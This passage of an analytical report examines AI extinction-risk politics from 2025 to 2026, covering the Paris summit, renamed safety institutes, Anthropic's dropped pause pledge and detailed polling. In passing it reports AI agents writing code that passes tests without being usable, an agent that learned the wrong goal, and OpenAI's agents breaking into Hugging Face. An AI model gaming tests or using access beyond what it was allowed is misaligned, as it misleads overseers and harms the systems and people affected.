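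Vance's reasons were mostly commercial and political. He wanted the most powerful AI systems built in the United States with American chips, and he told other countries that partnering with authoritarian regimes means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as DW reports. He objected at length to European rules on misinformation and privacy, but he did not dispute in those arguments that an AI system could escape human control.

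According to RUSI, the Times reported that the United States had demanded a declaration that did not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. That combination suggests the administration rejected existential risk because it saw the topic as part of an international agenda it disliked, not because it had studied the argument.

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the Paris declaration, more than twice as many as signed at Bletchley, but the text was short and dealt with access, jobs and sustainability. The United States and Britain both refused to sign (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*), for different reasons. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment, while a British spokesperson said it didn't "sufficiently address harder questions around national security".

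The British complaint is closer to the AI safety community's position. The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign the declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain's refusal may show it would defend the legacy of Bletchley. It also points to technical progress presented at the side events and to promising drafts of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

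The people who study extreme risks still lost serious influence at the Paris summit. Those risks had been the main subject at Bletchley, but in Paris they mostly talked to each other. The summit was also one of the few occasions in these years when someone on an official stage dismissed the danger itself.

### Two renamed institutes

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change". The new name was meant to reflect risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

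The clearest losers from the institute's renaming were people who worry about discrimination, though many people saw it as a defeat for AI safety. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the government had previously committed to using the institute to tackle a wider range of harms. Kyle answered that other programmes in his department deal with bias.

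The government continued to discuss loss of control after the institute changed its name. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) cited the *International AI Safety Report* for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore them". RUSI quotes him as saying that losing control of AGI "would be catastrophic". A minister who thought this was science fiction would be unlikely to raise it unprompted. The new name is therefore very weak evidence of a change in the government's beliefs, and the institute kept its staff and most of its purpose.

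The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

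CAISI would still test models under voluntary agreements with their developers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Its other tasks included assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries, protecting American companies from foreign regulation, and ensuring that the United States dominates international standards. The announcement did not mention the risk of people losing control of AI.

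Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for an advocacy group, described the renamed institute as continuing its core mission. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. Both have a point, because the government kept much of the testing but changed its purpose. An evaluator whose job includes helping companies innovate may find it harder to publish a result that would delay a product.

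Lutnick's talk of censorship shows how party politics hurt the AI safety community. Many Republicans objected to government pressure on technology companies over misinformation and bias, and "AI safety" could refer to policing those as easily as to preventing extinction. Dean Ball, who left his White House job in August 2025, said his impression had been that the Biden administration often regarded people worried about catastrophe as "useful idiots" for those who wanted to put a political agenda into AI systems. If he is right, part of the damage came from the community's association with people who had that agenda, and separating extinction risk more clearly from misinformation and bias might have prevented it. Kyle made that separation explicitly in Britain, and his institute kept loss of control within its remit.

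### GPT-5 and David Sacks

The other important case of open disbelief came in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. Many users found the model disappointing. On 9 August, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument, which in outline goes:

1. The warnings assumed a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves the others behind and quickly becomes superintelligent.
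2. If that were happening, the gap between the best model and the rest would be growing.
3. Instead, the leading models score similarly, keep overtaking each other and specialise in different things.
4. So the warnings were wrong.

Sacks added that vigorous competition among five American companies would help the country win the AI race and make it harder for any one company or government to control everything. He also wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the text on his blog, liked GPT-5 but agreed that it was evidence against the extreme scenarios, both destructive and utopian. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded that fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched.

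The third step described the market fairly, and it is evidence against anyone who had expected a runaway AI by then. But most rapid take-off scenarios begin only when AI can do most of the work of AI research, so until then both Sacks and the people he criticised would expect several companies to have similar models. In *AI 2027*, for example, the decisive events come about two years after Sacks wrote his post.

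Some of the warnings also don't depend on a single dominant AI. Several competing systems could take power from people, together or one after another, if none of them had goals that included people's interests. Models could also be dangerous without choosing their own objectives. The agent that ignored the coin and ran to where it used to be had learned the wrong goal from its training.

Sacks qualified his opening line, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that nothing guaranteed the situation would last.

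Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argues that OpenAI's choice of name caused much of the confusion. Earlier versions of GPT had been much bigger than their predecessors, so people expected GPT-5 to be a similar leap, but it was mostly a refinement. The system for choosing which model answered each request was also faulty at launch. On METR's measure of progress, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing exponential trend. The same newsletter reports METR's finding that AI agents often write code that passes automatic tests but isn't good enough to use, which is a reason for caution about such measures.

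Transformer feared that policymakers would conclude that AI was slowing down and lose interest in preparing for more powerful systems. That is plausible, but neither Transformer nor Sacks's post shows how many officials changed their minds. Sacks also had political and commercial reasons to welcome the news, since an administration that wants fewer rules benefits if the danger looks smaller. The episode is good evidence that disbelief became easier to express in Washington, but only weak evidence that it became more common.

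### A book and a call for a ban

Campaigners asked for more as officials became more dismissive. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A year later, Insider.gr called it the most extreme expression of a view that experts inside and outside the industry had held for years.

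General readers now had a book to associate with the warnings, and journalists could name it without much explanation. But describing a position as the most extreme version of a worry also implies that readers can share the worry without accepting the position. People buy books they disagree with, so even excellent sales would be stronger evidence of attention than of belief.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. This goes much further than the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which named no policy. Someone who thought extinction risk deserved attention but that companies should keep trying to build superintelligence could sign the 2023 statement but not this one.

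A signature on the newer statement is therefore better evidence of conviction, though people who aren't building superintelligence still give up little by signing it. By early 2026 no government had adopted the ban. The statement showed that publicly demanding a ban had become more respectable, but it did not give campaigners influence over the companies.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Leading companies rarely commit in advance to such a costly decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise.

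Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously. The company now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only in narrower circumstances. The new policy also provides for published risk reports with external review, and begins with recommendations for the whole industry.

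In a written explanation quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), Anthropic said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It said that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The argument is reasonable for one company deciding alone. Suppose three companies are close to building a dangerous system and only the most careful one stops. The other two will build it at about the same time as before, and the careful company will have less money and less say over what happens next. But each company can make the same argument about the other two, and if all three accept it, none of them will stop, even if all three would prefer that everyone did.

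Acting on this reasoning is also profitable. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company continues to keep careful people at the frontier or to make money, because it would do the same thing in either case. The original pledge was valuable partly because it would have let people tell the difference. Removing it gave them a good reason to trust the company's remaining promises less, especially those that would be expensive to keep.

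Commercial competition explains this decision better than disbelief in AI's dangers does. Anthropic's staff include some of the people most worried about extinction, and its stated reason assumes that AI without strong safeguards is dangerous. Competition was enough to override a safety commitment at the company most likely to keep one, as Tallinn might have predicted from his experience with OpenAI. Only a rule that also bound its competitors would have removed the reason Anthropic gave.

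## Public polls on AI and human extinction, 2023 to 2026

Americans became less worried about extinction risk from AI while governments and companies were losing interest in it, but their concern had begun to recover by mid-2025. The polling company YouGov has measured this concern since April 2023 by asking how concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

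### YouGov's repeated question

| Date | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | | | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |

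YouGov (2023) first asked the question shortly after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. YouGov (2023) repeated it that November and found slightly less concern. The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, an article about a survey with the same wording, probably also by YouGov. Concern fell from 43% to 36% over that year, a drop about twice the margin of error on the difference.

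The recovery in 2025 is less certain. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March and 43% in June. YouGov reports a margin of error of 4 points for each poll, so the 6-point rise only just exceeds the margin of error on the difference, which is about 5.7 points.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* highlighted the September 2026 results by ideology: 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If moderates fell between the two groups, the national total was between 44% and 61%, so concern was probably higher than in 2025 and may well have passed its 2023 level.

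### What the 46% measured

Critics of the first poll, by YouGov, suspected that the order of its questions had frightened people. Before asking about the end of the human race, YouGov asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then asked about a pause in AI development, mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity".

YouGov tested this with a second poll a few days later. It dropped the question about intelligence, asked about extinction before asking about a pause, and let people answer that AI could not end humanity. It also listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. Ten percent said extinction by AI was impossible, but 46% were still concerned about it. The order of the questions had evidently made little difference.

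One reason not to take the 46% too literally is that 25% of respondents in the same poll, once prompted, were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning any cause, and 43% were concerned. More were concerned about nuclear weapons alone, although nuclear weapons are only one way humanity could end. AI Impacts found the same pattern among researchers, who gave a higher average probability for losing control of AI than for all AI-caused disasters together.

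People can also think a threat is likely without being concerned about it. Forty-four percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, close to the share who were concerned about it. But 62% thought an act of God was likely to do so, and only 42% were concerned about that. Presumably, some people see no point in worrying about what they can't prevent, or don't think of an act of God as a bad thing.

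People who used AI tools somewhat or very often were more likely to be concerned about extinction than those who never used them (63% against 37%). Age may explain part of this, since younger people use AI more, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those over 65. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that Americans fear AI only because they have never tried it.

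### The polls of September and October 2026

Several American pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction.

Politico's poll, by the London firm Public First, let people choose between several levels of risk. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these figures together and wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

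Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In October, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked people to rate several possible consequences of AI's growth, and one third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

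Two other September polls asked about harm more generally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% said AI is having a negative effect on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Adults | Subject | Result |
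|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Degree of risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Worry that AI acts on its own to harm people | Most worried |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 | AI's effect on society | 39% negative |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |
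| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Degree of risk of human extinction | 33% high |

The extinction figures run from 33% to 73%, but much of that range comes from which answers each pollster counted. If Politico had counted only people who saw at least a significant risk, its headline figure would have been 37%. If Quinnipiac had counted only people who were very concerned, it would have reported 38%. Both are close to the 33% who told ABC that the risk was high. These answers don't mean quite the same thing, but together they suggest that roughly a third of American adults call the danger serious when a pollster mentions it, and another quarter to a third express milder concern.

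The ABC figure probably deserves the most weight, because Ipsos recruits that panel by random selection and the question explicitly mentioned extinction. Respondents could also read Politico's "destroy humanity" as the collapse of civilisation. Quinnipiac's wording is the easiest to agree with, because a danger can threaten human survival without killing anyone and "could potentially" covers any probability above zero.

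Even questions about likelihood don't give consistent results. In October 2025, Yahoo News and YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a poll of voters in early summer 2026 by the magazine The Argument, only about a quarter called extinction from AI likely. Adults who don't vote may be more worried than voters, but that could hardly explain the whole gap, so the wording and answer options probably matter more.

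"Somewhat likely" is also a vague phrase. Most Americans in Yahoo's poll said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, but when Rethink Priorities asked for a probability in 2023, the median answer was 15%. Many people apparently call something somewhat likely when they think it will probably not happen.

A condition in the question can make agreement even easier. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". People can agree with that statement even if they expect companies to use proper safeguards.

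Poll results also depend on whether people are offered the option to give no opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% called AI's effect on society negative and 11% called it positive, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. In the ABC poll, also by Ipsos, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided. Opinion can't have shifted that far in the three weeks between the polls. Many people who have no firm view will still choose a side if the pollster offers only two.

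### Whether the events of summer 2026 changed opinion

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the warnings from AI company staff followed in September. Reuters and Ipsos had periodically asked about AI's effect on society since March. The share of respondents who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far.

The Reuters and Ipsos poll had 1,277 respondents in September. If it had the same number in August, the usual 95% margin of error on the rise from 36% to 39% is 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277), or about 3.8 points. The 3-point rise is smaller than that, so chance could explain it. The August sample would have needed about 4,800 people for a rise of this size to exceed the margin.

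The August poll also came after the break-in, so the comparison could at best detect an effect of the September warnings. Quinnipiac University's March and September polls span both events. The March release, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In September the figures were 53% and 34%. The margin of error was 3.3 points in March and similar in September, so only a change of about 5 points or more would be distinguishable from sampling error.

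Americans had turned against AI well before July. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. YouGov's polls suggest that much of the change came early in that period. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in early April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

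These results are evidence that the summer did not transform public opinion of AI, but none of the repeated questions mentions extinction. A woman who already thought AI did more harm than good because it threatened her job would give Quinnipiac the same answer even if the September warnings convinced her that it might also kill everyone.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race could detect such a change, and the large rise among liberals suggests something did change. But that rise is measured from 2023, so it could have happened at any time in the three years, including the months when Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general. To isolate the effect of the summer, a pollster would have needed to ask about extinction in June 2026 and again in September with the same wording.

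### The party divide

Liberals and conservatives were almost equally worried about extinction in 2023, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart in YouGov's poll. Politico's poll that month found a smaller gap, with 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk.

Some of this difference comes from which groups each pollster compared. Harris and Trump both won votes from moderates, whom YouGov leaves out when it compares liberals with conservatives. If moderates' views fall between those of liberals and conservatives, including them narrows the gap between Harris and Trump voters.

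Chance could explain the rest of the 7-point difference between the two gaps, or even all of it. If Politico polled about 700 voters on each side, and YouGov polled about 300 liberals and 300 conservatives, the margin of error would be about 5 points on Politico's gap and 8 on YouGov's. The margin on the difference between the gaps would be about 9 points, which is larger than the difference itself.

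The gap also depends on which answer is compared. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down Politico's results further and shows that 17% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters considered the destruction of humanity almost certain. The largest gap was in the next group down, with 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters seeing a significant risk. A reporter could therefore use the same poll to show that both sides are equally likely to hold the strongest fears, or that Harris voters are more worried.

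YouGov ran two polls within a few days of each other in September that give different impressions of how partisan the subject is. CBS News concluded from one that views of AI don't closely follow party or age. In the other, for the Economist, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That 24-point gap is between the shares who chose the strongest answer to a question about AI risks in general. The gap could easily be smaller on a question about whether people worry at all.

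Democrats now seem more worried about extinction than Republicans. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans. In an earlier YouGov poll, from early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology in general ending the human race.

In YouGov's polls, the gap between liberals and conservatives opened between 2023 and 2026 because liberals became more worried. Conservatives' views hardly changed, even though President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Liberals may have been reacting against an administration that promotes AI, or against technology executives close to it, but none of these polls asked people why.

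### Support for slowing or stopping AI

Americans have favoured slowing AI development since pollsters first asked. In April 2023, 69% of respondents in YouGov's first poll supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. YouGov told them in the question that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for such a pause.

In its second poll, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the question:

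| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Technology leaders' call for a pause | 61% | 19% |
| That call, plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. The experiment found no large effect, so the leaders' names alone are unlikely to have created the majority in favour. But only about 333 people saw each version, so a difference of up to 7 points could have gone undetected.

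Support for a slowdown in 2026 depended heavily on the alternatives:

- In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted it to continue for the sake of the benefits.
- In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad.
- Quinnipiac offered four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

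Politico's question had no middle option, so its result, which looks like the weakest support for restraint, may understate that support. People who wanted slower development without a halt had to choose between pausing and carrying on, or say they didn't know, as 22% of respondents did. Quinnipiac's poll included an option to slow down.

CBS News reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely, while 30% in Quinnipiac's poll chose a halt with a condition for ending it. Both results could be accurate, because many people who would reject a permanent ban might accept a conditional halt.

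CBS also found that most people think the United States needs to develop AI faster than China does. This is hard to reconcile with wanting to slow down, unless China slows down too. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. But hardly anyone would oppose developing AI "safely and responsibly", so a question about losing a specific military advantage to China might get a different answer.

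Republicans are less keen on a pause than Democrats, but they don't clearly oppose it. In Politico's poll, Trump voters favoured a pause by 44% to 40%, which is effectively a tie, while Harris voters favoured it by 58% to 28%.

Rules for AI companies are more popular than a pause. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", so respondents were at least told of a drawback. In YouGov's polls, the share wanting more regulation rose only slightly, from 71% in March 2025 to 75% in April 2026, but the share wanting much more rose from 41% to 48%. In the ABC poll, even 54% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

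These polls don't show that voters would accept large sacrifices to slow AI down, or that the issue would decide many votes, since it ranks low among their priorities.

### Misuse, autonomous AI and trust in the companies

Most Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about losing control of it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it. The CBS poll found the same order.

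Quinnipiac's question made people choose, so the 52% may include many who fear autonomous AI almost as much as misuse. Misuse could also cause extinction, for example if terrorists used AI to design a disease. Still, the result means the 73% who were concerned about human survival can't all have been thinking mainly of AI escaping human control. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI researchers, who named misuse and malicious use far more often than existential risk.

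In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Larger shares saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), AI eliminating many jobs (65%), and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%).

Few Americans trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% did not trust them at all, 29% trusted them "not so much", and only 3% trusted them a lot. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

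Despite this distrust, about half of respondents in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had at least some trust in AI company leaders. Even if all of them consider the warnings sincere, roughly another quarter of the public must think so without trusting those leaders.

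That combination makes sense, because a person can believe that an executive is truly afraid of his product and trust him less because he keeps building it. It is bad news for the companies, but less so for AI safety, because only a minority suspect that the warnings are a sales trick, as journalists suggested about the 2023 statement. The public doesn't have much confidence in the political parties as an alternative, either. In the ABC poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI, while 26% preferred the Democrats and 19% the Republicans.

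### Britain and Russia

Concern about AI in general has also grown in Britain. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after the same week of warnings that preceded the American polls. "Impact" covers jobs and misinformation as well as catastrophe, so the rise doesn't show that British beliefs about extinction have changed.

In Russia, the pollster Russian Field and the science site Naked Science surveyed 1,800 adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026. They asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Eighteen percent said definitely justified, 41% said more likely justified, and 31% thought the fears were exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that more than 60% considered the fears justified, but the two figures add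 up to 59%.

The closest American comparison is Yahoo's poll of October 2025, in which 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. The similar results suggest that worry about losing control isn't limited to the United States. However, the Russian question is easier to agree with, because a fear can be justified even if the feared event is unlikely. But it mentions both sides, which may reduce the tendency to agree with whatever a pollster suggests.

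Older Russians were the most worried, with 68% of those over 60 considering the fears justified, compared with 49% of those aged 18 to 29. YouGov's 2023 poll found the opposite pattern for extinction in the United States, where young adults were twice as concerned as the oldest. But in YouGov's March 2025 poll, 66% of Americans over 65 said they were concerned about advances in AI, compared with 29% of those under 30. So the age pattern may depend more on whether the question is about extinction or general unease about AI than on whether the respondents are Russian or American.

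## How much the risk matters to voters

About a third of American adults call the danger of extinction from AI serious when a pollster mentions it, but far fewer treat AI as a voting issue. The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and reported the results in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

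"Don't care" is too strong a description of the 25%, since a voter who ranked AI third among her issues would be one of them. Only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and had AI in their top two issues. AI was therefore a top-two issue for about 7% of those who expected extinction (2/27) and 5 or 6% of everyone else (4/73). Rounding makes these shares approximate, but expecting AI to wipe out humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter prioritized AI.

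### Why so few voters make it a priority

Some of the 27% may not have a settled belief. In its April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities suggested that questions about a complicated and unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up because a pollster asked. If voters had answered The Argument's extinction question at random, those who said "likely" would have ranked AI as often as other voters did, which is close to what happened.

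But in Rethink Priorities' poll, people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely also worried more about AI and were keener on a pause, so the answers weren't random. A general dislike of AI could explain part of that pattern, because someone who dislikes AI may agree with most of the bad things a pollster suggests about it. The Argument could find out how settled the belief is by asking the same voters again a few weeks later.

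The danger may also seem far away. In the 2023 poll, 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% thought it was within 50 years. Most of those who expected it may therefore have thought it would come well after the next election. Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives. His poll gives this some support, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

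Jain compares AI to abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022, polls showed that voters disliked the idea, but not how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The comparison works better for unemployment than for extinction, because extinction would leave no voters to react, so a smaller disaster would have to prompt the reaction. Public concern can rise quickly after a disaster and then fade almost completely, as it did with terrorism. According to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026), 46% of Americans called terrorism their top concern in the month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and less than 1% did in August 2026.

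Whether voters feel powerless is harder to test. Rethink Priorities found that how much people worried about AI in their daily lives was more closely related to expecting it to do more harm than good than to expecting it to cause extinction. It guessed that people may worry more about losing a job because they feel they can do something about it. Voters might also see no candidate who would reduce the risk. About half of Americans trust neither party to handle AI, and even a terrified voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI may reasonably choose based on another issue, such as healthcare. To check this, a pollster would have to ask people like the 25% what they think a vote could change.

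AI risk competes with other issues for voters' attention. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war in Iran led the priorities Gallup measured in October. Of 1,057 registered voters, 50% called the economy extremely important to their vote, 50% healthcare and 47% the war (UA.News, *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*). Climate change came last of eleven issues, at 29%, despite decades of campaigning, so a low rank for AI doesn't mean that voters think the danger is imaginary.

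Competition from other issues best explains why so few voters of any kind choose AI. It doesn't explain why voters who expect extinction choose AI at almost the same rate as those who don't, since you would expect at least some of them to put human extinction ahead of petrol prices. Weak belief and the sense that extinction is far off explain that better, but The Argument's figures can't distinguish between the two.

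### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of existential risk from AI, asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, starting with the most probable. It counts people as aware of the risk if AI appears anywhere on the list. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. It recruits 300 American adults who are fluent in English through the online panel Prolific.

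| Survey | Named AI | 95% margin for 300 people |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | 4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 5 points |
| 2026, after the summer | 34% | 5 points |

The latest rise, of 10 points, is larger than the margin of error on the difference (about 7 points), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the summer's incidents caused it. That is plausible, but the previous survey was in December 2025, so some of the rise may have come before the summer.

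The Observatory also thinks awareness may be growing as fast as it did after ChatGPT came out, though it calls this speculative because it has so few data points. Its caution is justified. Assuming the last survey took place in October 2026, a straight line and an exponential curve drawn from the first result to the last both pass fairly close to the three in between. By October 2028, the line would reach 48% and the curve 78%. Any smooth curve could also miss a dip like the one in YouGov's polls in 2024, because the Observatory ran no survey between April 2024 and December 2025.

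The 34% isn't the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone, because even someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible has three blanks to fill. The Observatory says that some participants don't take its questions seriously, and it doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The question also brings up extinction, which makes it less open than the one O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers. People on an online panel may also think of AI sooner than other people do.

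The trend is still informative because the Observatory used the same question and the same source of participants each time. Nearly five times as many people named AI in 2026 as in 2022, so AI now comes to mind much more often when Americans think about how humanity might end.

### AI among other dangers

In Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll of 2,444 adults, an estimated 4% chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. AI also ranked behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI (6% against 3%), partly because so many Democrats chose climate change. The 4% is lower than the Observatory's 12% from the same month, as expected, because Rethink Priorities' respondents could choose only one cause.

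Chapman University's annual survey of American fears has a much higher place for AI, but not for extinction. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, an article on a Greek news site, reports that 1,221 adults took the survey online between 7 and 21 April 2026. The university ranks fears by the share of people who are afraid or very afraid of each one:

| Rank | Fear | Share |
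|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 61.1% |
| 2 | The United States in another world war | 58% |
| 3 | AI harming the political process | 51.9% |
| 7 | AI harming the economy | 49.7% |

According to Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear*, the margin of error of 3.79 points makes the order of the third to tenth fears uncertain. A presenter in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) asks whether AI is rising in the ranking, but this survey can't show that because Chapman had never asked about AI before.

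Chapman's figures are consistent with The Argument's 6%, because a person can fear twenty things on Chapman's list but can have only two top issues. The people who fear what AI will do to politics may also differ from those who fear extinction. In Chapman's survey, 46% of weekly AI users feared harm to politics, compared with 55% of people who never use AI. But in 2023, YouGov found that frequent AI users were more concerned about extinction than less frequent users.

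### Whether AI decided votes in November 2026

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won the House of Representatives and several races in Republican states. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes winners who had campaigned on unease about data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. These winners include Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas, and Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio.

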